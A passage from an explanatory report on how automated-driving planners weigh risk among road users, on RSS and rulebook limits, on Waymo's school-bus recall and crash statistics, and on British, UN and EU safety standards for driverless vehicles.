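| Least total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner nearly halved total harm, because a car that avoids crashes to reduce its own risk also spares the people it would have hit. The ethical planner lowered the total by only a further 0.33, which could easily be chance with so few crashes.

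The distribution of harm changed more. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by 1.91, more than half. Harm to the car's own occupants rose by 0.51, and subtracting the columns shows that harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07. So other motorists, who had no say in it, took on more of the extra harm than the driverless car's occupants did. This doesn't quite fit the idea of a car that makes sacrifices for cyclists, but it may still be fair, since other motorists are also protected by steel and airbags.

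The worst-off term, used alone, produced more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner did, presumably because a planner that ignores probability will choose a likely crash over a slightly worse but very unlikely one. Adding a cap on risk to the ethical planner helped more than any change of weights. Total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00 with a cap of one in 100,000, but rose to 12.73 with a cap ten times stricter.

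That last rise is probably due more to the simulator than to caution. The other road users in CommonRoad follow fixed paths and don't react, so they will drive straight into a car that slows down. For the same reason, the researchers could not test the responsibility principle, so it has a formula but no results. The scenes are also much harder than ordinary driving. The winning planners in CommonRoad's 2023 competition solved between 36 and 50 per cent of them. The harm figures are useful for comparing planners, but they don't predict injuries on real roads.

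Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners chose such similar paths that an observer could barely tell them apart in any one scene. The difference appeared only in the totals across scenes, so a passenger or police officer watching one car would have little chance of noticing that it was selfish.

Survey participants chose between distributions of risk, but nobody asked them how much delay a given reduction in risk was worth. Geisslinger set the weights for risk, speed and staying on the route by experiment while building the standard planner, and kept them fixed. In the cyclist example, the weight given to risk relative to speed determines whether the car waits.

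### Risk from the other person's position

A driver who cuts in from someone's blind spot may know exactly what he is doing, while the person he cuts in on has no idea he is there. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that planners miss this difference because they calculate risk only from the car's own point of view. They criticize Geisslinger's planner for this, and say it also ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each side. The first criticism is right, because the planner's harm formula doesn't account for what the cyclist can see. The second seems wrong, since the formula gives the cyclist a far higher figure than the driver.

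For each pairing of the car with another road user, Tolksdorf and colleagues' own planner estimates the risk to the car, given its uncertainty about the other road user, and the risk to the other road user, given that person's uncertainty about the car. An egoistic setting minimises the risk to the car, an altruistic setting minimises the risk to the other road user, and a collective setting minimises the average of the two. They tested these settings in 683 CommonRoad scenes of T-junctions, merging lanes and an American highway, with low, moderate and high uncertainty among the other road users.

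Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk cost of the three, because it put the car in a lot of danger and protected others little better than the collective setting did.

The car sometimes drove assertively even when it took other road users into account. In one merging scene, it accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back when they could not. Human drivers do much the same when they wait for eye contact before pulling out.

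The weak point is the estimate of what other people know. Almost no models can predict this yet, so the researchers multiplied the car's own uncertainty by a factor they chose, and used the same factor for everyone in the scene. A real car would have to work out, for example, that the van driver has seen it and the cyclist hasn't. The tests show how useful such knowledge would be if a car had it, but they don't establish that a car can get it.

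### Learning the price of risk by trial and error

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the ethical cost to train a driving system called EthicAR by reinforcement learning. The system is trained in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo recorded in American cities. At each step it chooses a speed, a sideways position and how far ahead to plan. It receives rewards for making progress and reaching its destination, and a separate cost that includes the terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off but omits the one for responsibility.

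The designers don't fix the exchange rate between reward and risk. They set a limit η on the accumulated cost, and training looks for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η),

where J is the expected reward and D is the expected cost. When the car breaks the limit, λ goes up and risk becomes more expensive. When the car is well within the limit, λ comes down. So λ is a price of risk, the same kind of number as the price of delay in the cyclist example, but training finds it. People still make the value judgement when they choose η. A limit on total risk may be easier to debate in public than an exchange rate, though it's harder to say what a given η means for one cyclist on one road.

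Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so a system that learns equally from all its experience will learn little about them. Li and Okhrin had their system replay the most informative moments more often. Without this, it failed to stay within the limit during training.

On 75 recorded scenes that were new to EthicAR, with the strictest of three limits, its average risk score for other road users was 0.071. A selfish version, whose cost covered only its own risk, scored 0.099, and a version with no risk cost scored 0.398. The risk to the car itself was 0.029 for EthicAR, 0.041 for the selfish version and 0.082 for the version with no risk cost. Li and Okhrin conclude that consideration for others also protects the passenger. That held at two of the three limits, but at the loosest one the selfish version was safer for its own passenger, at 0.025 against 0.031 for EthicAR. Scores also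 varied so much from scene to scene that the difference between EthicAR and the selfish version is much less certain than the difference between either of them and the version with no risk cost.

In one test scene, much like the example above, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a jam in the oncoming lane. The version with no risk cost tried to squeeze past. EthicAR stayed behind, although nobody had programmed it to give cyclists special protection.

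The rewards also contain value judgements. The car loses 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also loses 15 for leaving the road, so this part of the score penalises that as heavily as hitting a person. The separate risk cost partly makes up for this.

### How far to trust the estimates

All these planners compare very small numbers based on rough estimates. In the cyclist example, the total risk of the close pass is only 0.1 millionths lower than that of the wide one. If the true risk to the cyclist were 2.2 instead of 2.0, the wide pass would have the lower total. Comparing the risk to the worst-off person is much less sensitive to error, since the cyclist's figure would have to fall below 0.9 to change the result. When estimates are poor, this is a practical reason to give extra weight to the person in most danger, independent of any theory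 of justice.

Geisslinger lists several sources of error. The planner accounts for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not for errors in detecting or locating them. Its bell curves assign some probability to places off the road where a vehicle couldn't be, so it underestimates the chance of a collision on the road. The number of people in another vehicle is also unknown. And because the sum covers only road users that the car has detected, it leaves out a child hidden behind a parked van. To slow down for that child, the car needs a separate rule or a model of what might be hidden from its sensors.

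The harm scale also involves moral choices that are easy to miss. Since H is the chance of at least a serious injury, a badly broken leg and a death count the same. Geisslinger and colleagues did this deliberately to avoid ruling on which injuries are worse, but treating them as equal is also a moral judgement. In the crash data, a blow to the driver's side of a car did more harm than the same blow to the other side, because the driver's seat is never empty. The researchers called this difference a bias and made the two sides equal. One could just as well say the difference was accurate and that the correction gives up a little safety in return for even treatment.

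### Less protection for people at fault

The discount for responsibility is the most debatable of the five principles. Geisslinger and colleagues defend it as fair to people who follow the rules. They also think it could deter pedestrians from stepping in front of driverless cars knowing that the cars will stop.

Suppose the cyclist in the example is riding without lights, and the engineers set r at 0.5. The planner then counts only half of the cyclist's risk in the total, which drops from 2.2 to 1.2 for the close pass and from 1.5 to 1.35 for waiting. By this total alone, the car should pass close even if delay is given no weight, although passing close actually carries almost 50% more expected harm than waiting. The equality term still counts the cyclist's risk in full, and with the survey's weights it would be enough to make the car wait, though with a lower weight on equality it might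 not be.

The formula printed in the 2022 paper also contains a mistake. It divides the risks in B by the number of road users, but not the discount in F. With five road users and an r of 0.3, the risk to the person at fault enters as 0.2R − 0.3R, which is negative, so this part of the sum would favour paths that endanger that person more. Geisslinger describes this problem in the dissertation and fixes it by dividing the discount by the number of road users too.

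Even if the arithmetic is right, the deterrence argument is weak. Pedestrians can't see r, and a child who runs after a ball doesn't weigh the risks. A car also can't tell careless people from desperate ones, such as someone who runs into the road to escape a pursuer, an example Geisslinger and colleagues themselves mention. Courts judge fault after hearing the evidence, and they punish a missing bicycle light with a fine, not with a higher chance of injury. A more modest rule would use fault only to choose between paths with about the same total risk. That would protect careful people from bearing the risk of someone else's recklessness, without making the road more dangerous overall.

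### Whether a firm may favour its customers

The philosopher Brian Berkey has asked whether a company that makes driverless cars may program them to put its own customers first. One argument for this is that lawyers and bodyguards owe their clients more than they owe strangers, and a passenger who has paid for a ride might expect the same loyalty. Another is that customers can already buy heavier cars, which protect the people inside but do more damage to whatever they hit.

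Berkey argues that distributing risk fairly rules out cars that systematically favour their occupants over people in other vehicles. The comparison with a bodyguard seems to fail because a client may hire someone to protect him, but he can't give that person a right he doesn't have himself, such as a right to push danger onto a passer-by. The passenger also benefits from the journey, while the cyclist only bears the risk. Heavy cars aren't necessarily fair just because the law allows them.

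In the cyclist example, a little favouritism towards the passenger is enough to make the close pass score better than waiting. This happens once the planner weights the passenger's risk more than 2.4 times as heavily as anyone else's, even if it gives no weight to lost time. The close pass lowers the passenger's expected harm by 0.5 millionths and raises the cyclist's by 1.7 millionths.

A company does not have to put its customers last. Of the three planners that Tolksdorf and colleagues tested, the altruistic one did this and had the highest total risk. The collective planner, which weighted people inside and outside the car equally, had the same or lower total risk than the egoistic one at every level of uncertainty.

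## Safe distances, traffic law and when a car may break a rule

A planner that adds up weighted penalties can trade off any rule against other goals, such as saving time. Suppose passing a stopped school bus adds a penalty of 1,000 points and each second of delay adds 10. The car will pass the bus whenever it expects to wait more than 100 seconds. Engineers can raise the penalty for passing to a million points, but a long enough delay will still outweigh it. To rule the manoeuvre out, they need a hard limit, like the cap on risk in Geisslinger's planner.

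### How much distance is enough

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed the best-known set of such limits, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* starts with a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, surrounded by other cars, that can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. RSS is therefore meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes, but not that it is never in a crash.

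RSS quantifies five common-sense rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it can't see far, a rule that covers the child behind a parked van, whom Geisslinger's planner leaves out. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one.

For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between two cars driving in the same direction is

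d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the braking distance of the front car.

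For two cars travelling at 50 km/h, the safe gap is about 25 metres if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and about 15 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². Both figures are based on a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s².

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the rule will never hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. Every dangerous situation begins when the gap shrinks to d, and from that gap the required braking always stops the rear car in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed this part of RSS, using a theorem prover to show that no collision can happen in the model.

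The proof holds for both 25 metres and 15, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe gap, a lane carries about 1,670 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,500 with the shorter one. But if the 15-metre gap assumes braking at 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4, in the worst case the car will hit the stopped car in front at about 32 km/h. Choosing the assumed braking rate, b, therefore means trading traffic flow against injuries, much as choosing a weight does.

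The same is true of B, which is a guess about how hard the car ahead might brake. A very high B would make the guess almost always safe, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set these values because the values determine what each driver may assume about everyone else.

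### Assertive driving

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because a car following it would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of duties and permissions, reads it as forbidding aggressive driving while permitting assertive driving. It adds that the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

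In RSS the line again depends on assumed values. A car that moves in front of another has to leave a safe gap behind it, and people usually respond more slowly than software. If the driver behind takes one second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s², the gap at 50 km/h has to be 39 metres. Gaps that long are scarce in rush-hour traffic, so a car that waits for one may miss its exit. If the engineers assume braking of 6 m/s² instead, 27 metres is enough. The car can then merge more easily, but it relies on the driver behind to brake hard.

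Local habits make this harder. In the "Massachusetts left", a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light goes green, which surprises drivers new to Boston. A self-driving car that copies this turn takes a right of way it doesn't have, but waiting may confuse the drivers behind it.

### Putting the rules in order

Traffic rules conflict too often for a car to treat all of them as absolute. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) handle these conflicts by ranking the rules, a method they developed for the driverless cars of the Boston company nuTonomy. The example of the Massachusetts left comes from their paper, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

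Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a path breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, so a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as possible. To compare two paths, the planner looks at the highest-ranked rule on which they differ and picks the path that breaks it less. Lower rules matter only when the higher ones are tied, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

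In the simplest example, a car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. If another vehicle were approaching in the other lane, crossing would break the collision rule too.

The ordering is more controversial when the car is passing a cyclist. Suppose the car should leave 1.5 metres, but can leave only 0.9 metres without crossing a solid line. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the car crosses the line when the road ahead is clear; otherwise it stays in its lane and passes closer to the cyclist. Censi and colleagues tested the same choice with a stationary vehicle instead of a cyclist, and their planner switched between the two paths when they swapped the rules. Most people would want clearance to rank first for a cyclist, since the line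 is there to prevent collisions and crossing into an empty lane endangers nobody.

The car could also wait, but both of those rulebooks ranked the rule against getting stuck behind the obstacle above clearance and lane keeping, which made waiting the worst option. That makes sense for a parked van, which may not move all day. The same ranking would make the car overtake a cyclist at the first chance that avoided a collision, however little room it left. Deciding how high to rank progress is the same value judgement as deciding how heavily a weighted planner should penalise delay.

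Another problem with strict ranking is that being one centimetre short of the required clearance justifies driving any distance on the wrong side of the line, provided nothing is coming. And if the top rule minimised the probability of a collision, it would decide almost every choice of path, because two paths hardly ever carry exactly the same risk. In practice, engineers need a level of risk below which the planner treats paths as equally safe, and choosing that level is also a judgement.

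Engineers can also use weights within a rulebook by combining rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, as Censi and colleagues did for a lane change near a junction. Their road software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and left most of the other priorities open. They argued that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should settle the important ones after public debate. Britain has since drafted a principle on how driverless cars should obey traffic law.

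They were less cautious about the minimum clearance, and suggested that a car could learn it from data to suit the local driving culture. In a city where drivers usually pass cyclists at 80 centimetres, a car might learn to do the same. The rule against collisions would still rank higher, but the cyclist would have less protection if anyone made a mistake.

### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. The Austin school district counted 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools counted six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

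The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Waymo explained the behaviour in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes moved off because its software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

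Two reasonable rules had conflicted, and the software had followed the less important one. The rule about priority vehicles was older than the August release, so the wrong order had probably been in the software for some time before the new predictions exposed it. Waymo fixed this by no longer ranking "don't block the bus" above "stay stopped for the bus". The company installed the fix on 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

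The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pick-up and drop-off times, and NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply. According to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, the district said that the company refused and that another Waymo car passed a loading bus on 1 December, two weeks after the fix was complete.

A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car's priorities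 may have been correct, but they couldn't keep it stopped once the assistant had given it the wrong answer.

Another Waymo illegally passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

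The fix didn't stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. The safety researcher Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall didn't solve the whole problem. It is less clear whether the original fault remained, because the later incidents may have had other causes, as happened on 12 January. Most of the incidents came after the fix, which doesn't necessarily mean that the cars got worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix and NHTSA's investigation ran for almost a year after it. The total number of incidents is confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

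At the start of December 2026 the recall query was still open, and the NTSB had not published a probable cause. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Limits compared with weights

The school bus case shows why limits are attractive. A single video is enough to tell whether a car passed an extended stop arm, but not whether it gave a cyclist's risk the right weight. Other road users can also rely on a limit. A child who has learned that cars stop for the bus is in more danger from a car that nearly always stops than from traffic the child knows not to trust.

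Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison helps gauge the risk, but it does little to excuse the conduct, since the five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street were also breaking the law.

Limits also make it easier to assign blame. Under RSS, an investigator finds the moment when the gap became unsafe and asks which driver then failed to respond properly. But a car built to avoid blame doesn't always do the least harm. In a test by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 34 km/h, one of them coming the wrong way down the car's own lane. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the other lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, it stayed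 in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. If both vehicles had people in them, staying in the lane could injure someone more seriously.

Weighted costs handle unforeseen situations better than absolute limits. If a school bus breaks down with its lights flashing, a car with an absolute limit will wait behind it until someone intervenes, while a weighted planner will eventually go round. The usual solution is to let a person lift the limit, which makes the limit only as reliable as that person. On 12 January, that person was viewing the scene from another state and misjudged it. It would be safer to require a second person to confirm any answer that sends a car past a school bus, because a mistake could kill a child, whereas wrongly holding the car back causes only a short delay.

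Engineers can also limit where and when a car drives. According to NHTSA, Waymo found that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed, so it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. The restriction prevented a few dangerous trips but also ruled out many safe ones. The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction, covering a few hours of each school day.

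## How safe a driverless car should be, and how that is shown

A car can obey every limit its makers set and still crash too often. Regulators therefore need a standard for its overall driving and a way to check whether the car meets that standard before it has driven very far.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted on three possible safety standards before their 2022 report on driverless vehicles. Under these, a driverless car would have to be safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes a crash. Others have suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers.

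Suppose, with invented numbers, that average drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, and that 40 of these would not have happened if every driver had been as careful as a good one. A careful driver might then have 60 crashes over the same distance, 35 of them caused by other people's mistakes. A driverless car with 80 crashes would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. It would need to have only 35 to match a driver who never causes a crash. Never causing a crash is close to the goal of RSS, but a fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles will almost certainly cause one eventually.

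### Britain's ten draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Driverless vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The government published a draft for consultation in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposes that self-driving vehicles should:

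1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
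10. take account of the territory where they operate.

Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should also use data from similar places and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A company therefore could not rely on evidence that its cars were safer than the average driver in Phoenix.

The act allows a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the draft doesn't set one. A companion document of the same name, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought careful and competent driving an unambitious standard. Several argued that the public expects far more of driverless cars than of human drivers, as it does of trains and aircraft. Research by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could greatly increase public support.

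The government replied that a higher standard would add to international requirements and delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. Industry respondents said that nobody had defined such a standard or could measure it. The industry argument is weak because it applies equally to the standard the government chose. The department admits that the responses produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and members of the public in its workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. The argument about delay is better, but its strength depends on how much safer the cars are than the drivers they replace.

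The draft relies on behaviour that examiners can test instead of a definition. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' framework for driverless vehicles, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a comparison with drivers good enough to begin training as examiners. The department makes the risky assumption that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. An examiner can take a lot for granted about a person, for example that someone who stops for one school bus will recognise the next. Software can pass the same test and then make a mistake no person would, and every car running it may repeat that mistake.

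The government rejected a numerical target because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Another reason was that crash figures arrive too late to help the minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle. These are good reasons not to make a numerical target a condition of authorisation. But the minister must also report each year on whether the two aims are being met, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether roads had become safer without comparing numbers.

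The sixth principle includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If driverless cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 to 60 a year but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 15, they would probably breach this principle despite the fall in total deaths, though the word "disproportionate" leaves some room for argument. Elsewhere in the consultation, the department says the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which is a stricter rule than the draft contains.

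The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry body ITS UK supported the draft but wanted clear definitions and objective metrics. No final version seems to have appeared yet. The government plans to put one before Parliament in 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

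### The new UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles. It adopted them in two forms because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, including the EU, Japan and Britain. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must consider adopting it but may decline and give its reasons.

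Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it was expected to take effect within about a month of the June vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), issued on 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the agreement's 62 members (at least 13) object. That is unlikely, since those that voted were unanimous, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

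Both texts require a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is safe. One claim might be that a car will stop for a child who steps out from behind a parked van on a street with a 30 km/h limit. The argument would explain why the car's sensors and brakes are good enough, and the evidence would come from simulation, a test track and public roads. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system and keep reporting on the vehicle's performance after launch. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these processes than on pass-or-fail tests.

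A driverless car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance that Britain proposed in May 2026 on how to apply this benchmark. A manufacturer would explain how it had applied the benchmark and could use either a model of a human driver or a list of behaviours, so two companies could meet the same standard by quite different measures.

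In comments to NHTSA, the American regulator, Consumer Reports (2026) argued that a hypothetical driver is not an adequate standard without objective criteria, and warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". That risk is mainly American, because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and NHTSA usually steps in afterwards. Under Regulation 185, a government authority reviews the safety case before approving a vehicle (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 68 per cent wanted stricter safety standards for driverless cars than for ordinary ones.

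Both the UN and the EU require a vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defined unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. The definition doesn't mention a careful driver, although manufacturers must take data on careful driving into account, where it exists, when they set their own targets. Because the definition refers to overall risk, the driverless cars in the city with more cyclist deaths would pass. The EU has separate rules for crashes in which some harm is unavoidable.

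A footnote in the regulation suggests a figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average speed of 25 mph (40 km/h), that is one death per 250 million miles. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

### Why deaths are a slow measure

Deaths are so rare that a car has to travel a very long way before their absence means much. If a car kills people at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is

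P(no deaths) = e^(−λn).

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its makers need a distance so long that a car with that death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a death:

n = ln(20) / λ = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. If one person dies along the way, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and with two deaths it rises to 578 million. Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

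By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million miles without a death that the test requires. But people have died in at least two crashes involving these cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of vehicles that included an empty, stationary Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck the rider. Neither crash suggests that Waymo's software drove badly, but the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes deaths that the other driver caused, so these deaths count too. Waymo therefore hasn't driven far enough to pass the test.

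The figure of 1.09 is also a poor benchmark for robotaxis, because it covers rural roads and freeways as well as city streets. And the formula assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Its cars had driven many millions of miles before the update that sent them past school buses.

A difference in injury rates can be shown much sooner than a difference in death rates. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where it operates. A car with half that rate would typically need to drive only about three million miles before we could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was lower. But a car that avoids minor injuries might still be bad at avoiding deaths.

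Near misses are more common still. Research that the European Commission presented to UN experts in October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Comparing the gap to the vehicle ahead in one crash and one stretch of normal driving would identify the crash about 88 per cent of the time. That makes the gap a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that a fleet with half as many near misses will have half as many deaths.

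### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The table covers the 271.3 million miles and counts every crash, regardless of fault. The counts in the last two rows are worked out from Waymo's percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
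| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain much of the difference, even though only three serious crashes were observed. The true average could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85 per cent.

The figures for human drivers come from police records. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes. This correction is uncertain, and Waymo acknowledges under-reporting may vary between cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

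Differences between cities are harder to interpret. Waymo's injury rate is 90 per cent below the human rate in San Francisco and 71 per cent below it in Phoenix, mainly because the human rates differ so much, at 6.71 and 1.95 per million miles. Waymo's own rates are much closer together, at 0.67 and 0.56.

Waymo improves least on rear-end crashes. It had 88 that involved injuries, compared with an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of all its injury crashes. A car can do little to prevent being hit from behind, except avoid braking hard without good reason.

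CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that the figures might be less impressive if Waymo compared its cars only with new ones that have modern driver assistance. Researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re had already made a similar comparison, using insurance claims from 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of the human-driven cars explains very little of the difference. The study relied on Waymo's data, and its injury figures were based on only two injury claims. However, claims have the advantage of reflecting who was liable, unlike the crash counts.

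The comparison with average drivers is a more serious limitation, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A careful driver would need about 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo. That seems unlikely, since careful drivers still get hit by careless ones, but crash records can't show this directly. The results also apply only to one company and to the roads where it has driven, which Quartz (2026) describes as urban and pre-mapped.

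### An attentive driver in Santa Monica

Waymo compares its cars with a computer model of a careful driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. The model estimates when such a driver would notice a conflict and start to brake. In a 2022 study, Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with either the model or its own software. The model avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes, and the software avoided 75 per cent.

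Waymo applied the model to a real collision in January 2026. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. According to Waymo, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). At that speed, the car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy as it had when it hit the child.

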